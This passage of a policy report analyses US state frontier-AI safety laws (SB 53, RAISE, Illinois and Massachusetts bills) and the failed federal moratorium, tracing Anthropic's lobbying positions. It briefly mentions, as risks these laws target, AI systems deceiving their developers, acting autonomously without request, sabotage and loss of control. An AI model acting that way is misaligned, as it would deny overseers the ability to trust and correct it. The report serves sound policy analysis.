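| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Penalty before harm | Mostly only for an imminent risk | Yes |
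| Injunctions against developers for safety violations | For any violation | No provision |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from the developer in the earlier example, which skipped a promised test of whether its model could help with biological weapons, even though no harm had followed. On this point SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047. If the developer had left the test out of its framework, the state could not have objected under SB 53, as long as the framework covered the required topics.

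This is close to the limits Anthropic requested in 2024 on enforcement before harm occurs, but SB 53 lacks the liability rule that the company proposed that year as the main deterrent. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release, pointed out that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI. Injured people can still sue under existing law and use the published framework as evidence.

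### What legislators dropped

Amendments on 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, weakened the bill considerably. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for members of the Assembly, lists the changes. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Finally, they removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature each year from 2027.

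The audit requirement was the most important loss, because audits would have shown whether developers' reports were truthful. Wiener later predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom himself signed two laws on standards for AI auditors in September 2026, CBS News reported.

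*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Trade associations that opposed the bill thanked Wiener for the September amendments, which fits that account. Anthropic's public proposal does not show whether the company sought these changes. The proposal gave a revenue threshold of about $100 million as an example, and the final law covers fewer companies than that threshold would have. However, the amendment on audits brought the bill into line with Anthropic's proposal.

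### The endorsement and its reasons

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It said that federal law would address frontier AI safety better than "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would advance before Congress agreed. It praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies and for relying on disclosure rather than on what it called the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047.

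Anthropic's main argument was that as models become more powerful, a developer might publish less or test less to keep up with its rivals. If the law requires every large developer to disclose its practices, none gains an advantage by withholding them.

The company cited the working group's "trust but verify" principle and said that SB 53 implemented it through disclosure. This is only partly right. The law gives the public more to read, and whistleblower protection helps to expose false claims, but the working group had said that independent verification was necessary too. (Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, would join the company as chief global affairs officer.)

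Anthropic also suggested improvements to SB 53. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The last two suggestions conflicted with recent amendments, in which legislators had simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage. Anthropic had made its support for SB 1047 conditional on the changes it requested, but it did not do so for SB 53. It also did not ask legislators to restore the audit requirement.

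The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the bill as a blueprint for other states when he signed it on 29 September.

### The opponents

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. *Artificial intelligence models* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) also lists the Business Software Alliance and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. Supporters included labour unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill.

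The three trade associations argued in a joint letter that the bill's requirements should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They noted that a small company can build a dangerous model, gave China's DeepSeek as an example, and quoted the working group's own warning against thresholds based on company size. SB 53 does cover a small company that crosses the compute threshold, but it requires little of that company and sets no civil penalty if it ignores the disclosure rules. The law does not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. The objection is a good reason to extend the law to more developers, but it does not show that the duties on large ones are wrong.

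The associations also said that existing whistleblower law was sufficient because it gave employees a clear test of whether the employer had acted illegally. Bommasani and colleagues had identified this test as a weakness, because a company might create a serious risk without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. SB 53 closes part of this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework.

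The associations also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. They feared that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the confidential reports on internal models, and they did not want developers to have to justify redactions. The statute already bases the penalty on severity and lets developers withhold trade secrets and security details. If developers did not have to justify redactions, they could remove the most important parts of their frameworks without telling outsiders why.

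### What the endorsement cost Anthropic

Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It had been publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and had released detailed reports on its models. For Anthropic, the bill mainly added confidential reports to the state, incident reporting and formal whistleblower procedures. The company also accepted a risk of fines, but these were small for a business of its size. Its endorsement is therefore little evidence of whether it would support a law that made it delay a model or pay for a disaster.

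The law could still require much more change from companies that publish less than Anthropic does. Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they published. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for measures to reduce them.

Anthropic's argument about competition is strongest on whether developers publish their frameworks at all, because if one stops, everyone can see that it has broken the law. The argument is weaker on the safety practices that the frameworks describe, because competition can still lead a developer to weaken them. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards when a model succeeds at 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and a rival is about to release a better model. Under SB 53, the developer can raise the threshold to 40 percent as long as it publishes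 the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public will find out about the change.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for failing to run a difficult test it promised, but not for skipping one it never promised. SB 1047 would have discouraged weak promises by requiring reasonable care. Under SB 53, the main pressure against them comes from customers, researchers and journalists who compare companies' frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish more without changing what they do.

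### Compliance and enforcement

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic grades its models' capabilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents. The company argued that SB 53 stops developers from abandoning these practices "quietly" as competition increases, and called for a similar federal law.

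Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that it said might exceed or differ from the legal requirements. This lets the company choose which promises to put in the document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic could still face a penalty for misleading the public about its voluntary policy, because SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But if it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy and admitted doing so, the state would struggle to show a violation.

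The first prominent allegation under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute depended partly on whether the model was autonomous enough for the extra safeguards to apply. The Midas Project said that OpenAI could not prove that the model was not autonomous enough, and should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called SB 53 a low floor because a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

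The case shows how a published framework can help an outside group identify a possible violation within weeks of a law taking effect. It also shows why audits matter, since OpenAI had written the rule, decided how it applied and held most of the evidence. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's resources may be limited. The California Legislature's analysis estimated that any enforcement staff would cost at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

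Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge the law. Official evidence is still scarce because the state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. Some developers have still concluded that the law needs additions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June 2026 that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

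## Liability and audit bills in New York, Illinois and California

SB 53 left open who is liable when a model causes a disaster and who checks a developer's safety claims beforehand. Legislators in several states took up these questions in 2025 and 2026. One Illinois bill would have protected developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, and a Massachusetts proposal would require them to pay outsiders to test their models three times a year.

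### The liability shield in Illinois

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill dealt with "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

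A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met these conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol and followed it up to the model's release;
- it published a transparency report with the model, summarising its risk assessments and what it did about them.

The bill did not fine developers that published nothing. They would simply have remained liable under ordinary law.

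SB 3444's conditions were easy to meet. A protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and nobody had to judge whether these were adequate. Complying with another state's similar law would also count as complying with the bill, so a company that already published its documents under SB 53 could probably have qualified for the liability shield with little extra work. SB 3444 covered any model above either 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs, whereas SB 1047 had required both. This broader definition would have protected more developers, although a broader definition normally puts duties on more of them.

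Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help with biological weapons by using a short questionnaire that any competent biologist would call inadequate. It publishes a summary of the test, follows its protocol and releases the model. Attackers then use the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under ordinary tort law, the victims' families could sue for negligence, arguing that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. If the same attack had killed 60 people, injured few others and done less than $1 billion in damage, the bill's liability shield would not have applied, and the families would have had to prove only negligence. The bill would therefore have made the developer easier to hold liable for the smaller disaster, even though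 liability already deters the largest disasters least.

A reasonable argument for limiting liability is that a developer that could lose everything because of one user's crime may hold back a useful model, and insurers may refuse to cover an unlimited loss. Congress limited the liability of nuclear plant operators in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for similar reasons, but it required them to carry insurance so that victims would be paid. SB 3444 required neither insurance nor a compensation fund.

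OpenAI supported the bill. Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026) that the company thought this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* suggested that OpenAI was also motivated by wrongful-death lawsuits filed against it by families of people who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Those suits may have made the company more wary of liability in general, but SB 3444 would not have blocked them, since each concerns far fewer than 100 people.

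Anthropic announced its opposition to SB 3444 in April 2026, in a statement that Wired reported first. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should make companies accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the shield, which covered only critical harms and did not protect reckless developers. But the objection fits Anthropic's 2024 request that courts consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding liability. Under SB 3444, publishing and following a protocol would have been enough, however poor it was.

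Two law professors also criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent and recklessness are unusual tests for highly dangerous activities, for which the law often holds companies liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". The experts Munis consulted did not expect the bill to pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

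Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which covered both catastrophic risk and child safety. It would have required developers to publish a plan for both and to report incidents. It would also have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic was therefore willing to support new liability in a state bill, though for harms to individual children rather than the mass-casualty events it had written about in 2024.

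### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol, show the state a nearly complete copy on request, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined using the same 100-person and $1 billion thresholds as SB 3444. The Attorney General could seek an injunction or a fine of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations.

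An earlier version also required an outside review of each safety plan and protected employees who raised concerns. Legislators removed both provisions before the final votes, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, which mentions worries about the cost and effectiveness of audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says instead that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and lost it in later negotiations. The June text contains no such requirement, so MultiState's account is more accurate.

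Anthropic had no official position on the bill when it passed, as TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported. But co-founder Jack Clark criticised it on X that month, writing that the company had given feedback on the bill and still had "some concerns" despite improvements. He thought that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency and that the country should ideally have a single rule. The table compares his specific objections with the June text and its replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

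| Clark's objection | Text passed in June 2025 | Replacement signed in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The definition of a safety incident is too broad | Includes unauthorised use of a model, or autonomous behaviour nobody requested, if it is evidence of increased risk | Limited to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to dangerous deception of the developer |
| 72 hours is too short for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
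| Minor violations could bring fines of millions of dollars | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, depending on severity | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, depending on severity |
| Developers may get no chance to fix a weak safety plan before enforcement | No right to correct it first | No such right in the penalty section |
| The fines endanger smaller companies | Covers developers that spent more than $100 million on computing | Fines for breaking the safety rules fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue |

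Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, replied that parts of Clark's thread were misleading. He said that the bill applied only to very well-funded companies, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, he wrote, and RAISE required only a short initial report. He argued that giving companies a right to correct violations first would leave the Attorney General with little power.

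Bores was right about smaller companies. The June text could cover one only in unusual cases, for example if it bought all the rights to another developer's frontier model. Clark had a better case on the definition of an incident. "Unauthorized use of a frontier model" might include any customer who breaks the terms of service, and the developer would have had to work out within three days whether that was evidence of increased risk. He was half right about fines, since the text allowed a fine for any violation but tied its size to severity.

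The criticism came before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign the bill. The trade group CCIA was asking her to veto it, and a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was reportedly planning to spend more than $100,000 against this and other New York AI bills. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported Clark's comments as part of the same industry resistance. Anthropic did not ask for a veto, but one of its founders gave the bill's opponents an argument they could quote. They were already using the weakest part of that argument, which concerned smaller companies.

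Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after the industry lobbied her, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original text on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

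Much of the replacement follows SB 53, including the revenue threshold and the ten topics that a framework must cover. It drops the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model and the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. A developer that skipped a promised test would face a first fine of at most $1 million, down from $10 million in the June text.

The replacement also created a specialist office for frontier AI, which neither the June text nor SB 53 includes. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay its costs. They must file a disclosure statement with it every two years, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. This requirement is much weaker than a licence that depends on a model's safety, because the statement mainly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts.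 Still, Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to drop a planned specialist agency funded by fees.

Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when Hochul signed RAISE. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, citing The New York Times, reports that both companies welcomed having similar laws in two large states. Anthropic's policy page now lists RAISE among the laws it has advocated. That description is generous, since Anthropic took no official position during the 2025 votes and publicly supported the bill after Hochul had secured changes to it. Some of those changes matched Clark's objections, but the rest of the industry was telling the governor much the same.

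### Audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require large frontier developers to have outside audits. SB 315 passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law uses the $500 million revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency will enforce it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens cannot sue under it.

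The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Developers must give monthly updates to employees who raise concerns through their anonymous channels, and employees can also use the Attorney General's hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

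An auditor under SB 315 checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. If the developer promised to test a model for help with biological weapons and skipped the test, the auditor should find out, even if no employee speaks up. This fills the largest gap in SB 53, where outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word. But the auditor cannot control what the developer promises, and audits may even strengthen the incentive to promise less, because they make broken promises more likely to be discovered.

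The technology industry, except for Anthropic and OpenAI, lobbied hard against SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Anthropic's policy page also lists SB 315 among the laws it has advocated. The page is undated, so it is weak evidence of when the company came to support the audits or whether it asked for changes.

Anthropic did not ask for audits in its 2025 transparency proposal or its SB 53 endorsement, though legislators in other states had already proposed them by then. In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner had introduced a bill that included third-party audits, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in July 2025. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which preceded SB 315, would have required an audit every year and a new risk assessment every 90 days.

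The company's view had changed by 10 June 2026, when it called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Legislators had passed SB 315, but Pritzker had not yet signed it.

### Testing the model itself in Massachusetts

Anthropic took a position in Massachusetts while the outcome was still open. The state's senators had put AI safety rules, including a requirement to hire outside auditors, into a broad economic development bill. In July 2026, before the floor debate, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported an Anthropic-funded poll in which 75 percent of voters said they would support the rules. Support for safety rules is common in surveys, and a sponsor with a stake in the result has a reason to choose favourable wording. The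 figure is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's effort than of what voters would say after hearing both sides.

By September the proposal would have required developers to have independent evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months. Anthropic and several safety groups backed it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which cited The Information. OpenAI had written to legislators in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois. The language was then before a conference committee, which would decide whether to keep it in the bill, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which also drew on The Information.

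Anthropic and OpenAI could both accept a yearly check on whether a developer keeps its promises, but they differed over whether outsiders should also examine the models. An evaluator who tests a model directly may find a danger that the developer's framework doesn't mention, and Illinois auditors have no duty to look for such dangers. More frequent evaluations would also help because a developer may release several models between annual audits. But three evaluations a year cost more, and evaluators need access to models that developers have good reason to guard closely. States would also need enough people who can do the work well.

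### Who audits the auditors

When a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient because it will want to keep the client. Accounting firms have the same problem with the companies they audit. Illinois's SB 315 addresses it with rules on competence and conflicts of interest.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on standards for AI auditors, CBS News reported. AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors, which could help the state track who is doing this work. The registry would be more useful if California restored the audit requirement it cut from SB 53. Anthropic's support for audits in Illinois and Massachusetts is not evidence that it backed either California law.

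### How Anthropic's positions moved

Anthropic has supported mandatory disclosure since 2024, and its resistance to other measures has weakened at different rates. In 2024 it wanted 15 days to report incidents, and in 2025 Clark still objected to a 72-hour deadline, but the company welcomed RAISE with that deadline in it. It also accepted New York's new office and fines for breaking promises when no harm resulted. All of these were milder than what it had first opposed. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is a tenth of the maximum in the June text, and the office has little power over a model's safety.

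Anthropic has been most reluctant to accept laws that let a state stop a model's release. It came closest to doing so in its guarded letter to Newsom about SB 1047. It supported RAISE only after Hochul and the legislators agreed to rewrite it.

Anthropic's stated position on liability has been more consistent than its choice of bills. It proposed liability as the main deterrent in 2024 and opposed the Illinois liability shield in 2026. But it also backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which leave victims of a catastrophe to rely on existing law, without making its support conditional on a new liability rule.

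Anthropic's position changed most on audits. It may have been following legislators, since several bills had included audits before Anthropic asked for them. Its own explanation, given in June 2026, was that transparency was no longer sufficient as models became more powerful. Its actions in Massachusetts favour that explanation, because it backed a stricter rule there than any state had enacted, even though two of its main competitors opposed the rule and Anthropic would itself have had to pay for the evaluations.

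## Opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a clause suspending most state AI laws for ten years, IAPP reported. If the Senate had accepted the bill, no state could have enforced SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Anthropic publicly opposed the clause, although it agreed with the clause's supporters that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable.

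### What the House clause would have barred

*Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, reproduces the clause in full. The clause would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. They could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to.

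"Automated decision system" covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, so the clause would have affected much more than chatbots and frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), from the office of the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, lists Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, city bans on rent-setting software, and privacy laws in 17 states that let people opt out of profiling.

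The clause had two exceptions. One protected laws that made AI easier to adopt, if they met three conditions:

- their primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up official procedures for adopting it;
- they put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed it or a general law applied it equally to comparable systems without AI;
- any fees were reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

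The other exception protected any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

A law had to meet all three conditions to be exempt, because they were joined by "and". An ordinary consumer fraud statute treats AI like any other product, but its main purpose is not to help companies adopt AI. Under a literal reading, such a statute did not qualify for the exemption, and it would have survived only if courts decided that it did not "regulate" AI at all. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the moratorium as displacing only laws that were not generally applicable. The drafters probably intended this, but their wording would have allowed companies to argue otherwise.

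The criminal exception would have let a state prosecute the maker of an election deepfake under an AI-specific law, but would not have let the state allow the candidate to sue for damages under a similar law. A state could also have kept a frontier safety law in force by making violations a crime. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, so California could not have enforced it until July 2035.

### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

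Republicans were passing the budget bill through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a bill by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule restricts provisions in such bills that have no real budgetary purpose. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the rule would probably block a standalone ban on state laws.

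Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants. His draft of 5 June would have required states to stop enforcing AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which had about $42 billion to extend internet access. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed a ten-year pause but warned in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025) that the link could undermine innovation in both AI and broadband.

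Later in June, Cruz limited the condition to states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund. He called this voluntary, while Cantwell said it still held the full $42 billion "hostage", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Judging by the legal analysis in LawAI's *The AI moratorium*, each was partly right. A state could refuse the new money and enforce its AI laws without risking its existing grant, but if it took the money and then enforced an AI law, it could lose both. For example, a state with a $1 billion grant that accepted another $12 million would have put all $1.012 billion at risk.

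LawAI noted that wealthy states such as California and New York could refuse the money and keep regulating, while poorer, more rural states might accept it. The revised text might therefore have spared SB 53 and the RAISE Act while suspending AI laws elsewhere, leaving developers without the uniform national market that supporters wanted. Cantwell doubted that states would have a free choice, because she thought the Commerce Secretary could force them to take the new money.

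On 29 June, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the ban would have lasted five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety and artists' voices if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell objected that companies would call any effective rule an undue burden, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She also claimed that the ban would override decades-old laws on robocalls. This claim is less convincing, because a machine that only dials numbers does not obviously produce a score or recommendation.

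The compromise collapsed within about a day. Blackburn said it could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

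### Amodei's argument in The New York Times

Amodei had published his essay against the moratorium on 5 June, while senators were considering the House version. The argument, as Quartz reported it, can be set out in four steps:

1. AI is advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze. Amodei thought that it could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".
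2. Congress has no clear plan for a federal response.
3. A moratorium would therefore stop states from acting while leaving no national policy as a backstop.
4. Congress and the White House should instead create a federal transparency standard, so that the public learns about emerging risks.

Amodei concluded that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument", but his argument left open whether a federal law should eventually override state ones. In its July 2025 response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic shared the administration's concern about an "inconsistent and burdensome patchwork" and called for a single national transparency standard. But it still opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens "if the federal government fails to act". In October, Amodei (2025) repeated in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American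 AI leadership* that a uniform federal approach would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic therefore disagreed with many supporters of the moratorium largely over whether federal rules had to be in place before state laws were blocked.

### The case for the moratorium

By June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 AI measures that year, according to Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that it was hard to see how his company could comply with 50 different sets of regulations.

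Small companies would have more trouble than large ones, because much of the cost of understanding a law is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose complying with each state's rules costs $40,000 a year. Complying in all fifty states would cost $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 40 percent for one with $5 million. The small company might have to stay out of some states or give up its product.

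State regulation also faces a democratic objection. If California's rules change how a developer trains a model used across the country, people in Ohio live with decisions by legislators they cannot vote out. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the federal government should set the rules for interstate commerce.

Cruz and Jay Obernolte, a California congressman, added that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the AI race. Cruz predicted that it would drive AI development out of the United States. If American developers have only a small lead, even modest delays could matter.

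### How well Amodei's argument holds up

Rapid progress in AI could make both state laws and a federal moratorium obsolete, but the moratorium would have been harder to change than most state laws. Its supporters could argue against Amodei that laws written in 2025 may be obsolete by 2027, and Anthropic itself had warned California in 2024 that officials who set safety standards too early might choose the wrong ones. But a state can amend its law the following year, while lifting a federal ban early would require both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.

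Later events support Amodei on this point. Bullock says the Trump administration's view changed markedly after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI began to consider mandatory licensing for frontier models. A moratorium enacted in July 2025 would have been less than a year old when Mythos was announced, and even Cruz and Blackburn's five-year version would have had more than four years left.

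Amodei was also right that Congress had no replacement ready. The moratorium contained no safety standard, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed that the budget bill created "a single national standard for AI". Moreno's commerce argument supports letting Congress decide, but does not explain why Congress should suspend state rules before agreeing on its own. The Airline Deregulation Act is a better precedent for the moratorium, because Congress displaced state rules to leave airlines to the market. But federal safety regulation of airlines continued.

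Suspending state laws would reduce the pressure on Congress to write a national one, since companies already free of state rules would have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange. A supporter could reply that a suspension would give Congress time to write a good law, but Obernolte's later work suggests that the pressure matters. He supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. The draft he released with Lori Trahan in 2026 included safety reporting and outside audits. He would have had less reason to make that bargain if Congress had already suspended the state laws.

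Amodei's claim that a moratorium would leave no backstop was too strong. State criminal laws and existing federal laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, would still have applied to AI. The executive branch has also acted against a frontier model without a new statute. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice required the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls such powers ad hoc and potentially legally questionable, so they are a poor substitute for rules a developer can read in advance.

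The moratorium would have suspended rules that states had already enacted on discrimination, rent-setting and deepfakes. On catastrophic risk, it would mainly have blocked future laws, because no state had a frontier safety law in force when Amodei wrote his essay. SB 53 passed three months later.

A federal transparency standard would have met only some of the objections to state laws. It would have given frontier developers one set of disclosure rules, and Anthropic's July 2025 proposal exempted small companies. But most state AI laws deal with other subjects, mainly health care, government, crime, employment, elections and the courts, according to Tuquero. Under Anthropic's proposal, a small company that sells hiring software would still have faced rules that differed from state to state.

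The cost argument is therefore strongest for businesses that use AI in regulated areas and weakest for frontier developers. The transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws are substantially identical, according to Bullock, so a developer can reuse much of its work. It must still account for some differences, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's audit requirement.

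The China argument also depends on what a state law requires. SB 53 largely formalised what many large developers already did, so it is unlikely to slow them much. A law that delayed releases would be a stronger example for Cruz. Amodei answered in October 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was a greater danger to American leadership than one state law limited to the largest companies. He may be right, but state laws could still do some harm to that leadership.

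Some critics thought Amodei's real aim was to weaken competitors. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that an established company's call for regulation deserves scepticism. Anthropic's motive is relevant to judging the rules it proposed, but not to whether Congress had a replacement for the state laws it was about to suspend.

### Anthropic's part in the defeat

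Opposition to the moratorium was widespread before Amodei published his essay. Securities regulators had written to Congress in May, and at least 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent a letter two days before the essay appeared. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, had said she would have voted against the House bill if she had known it contained the moratorium.

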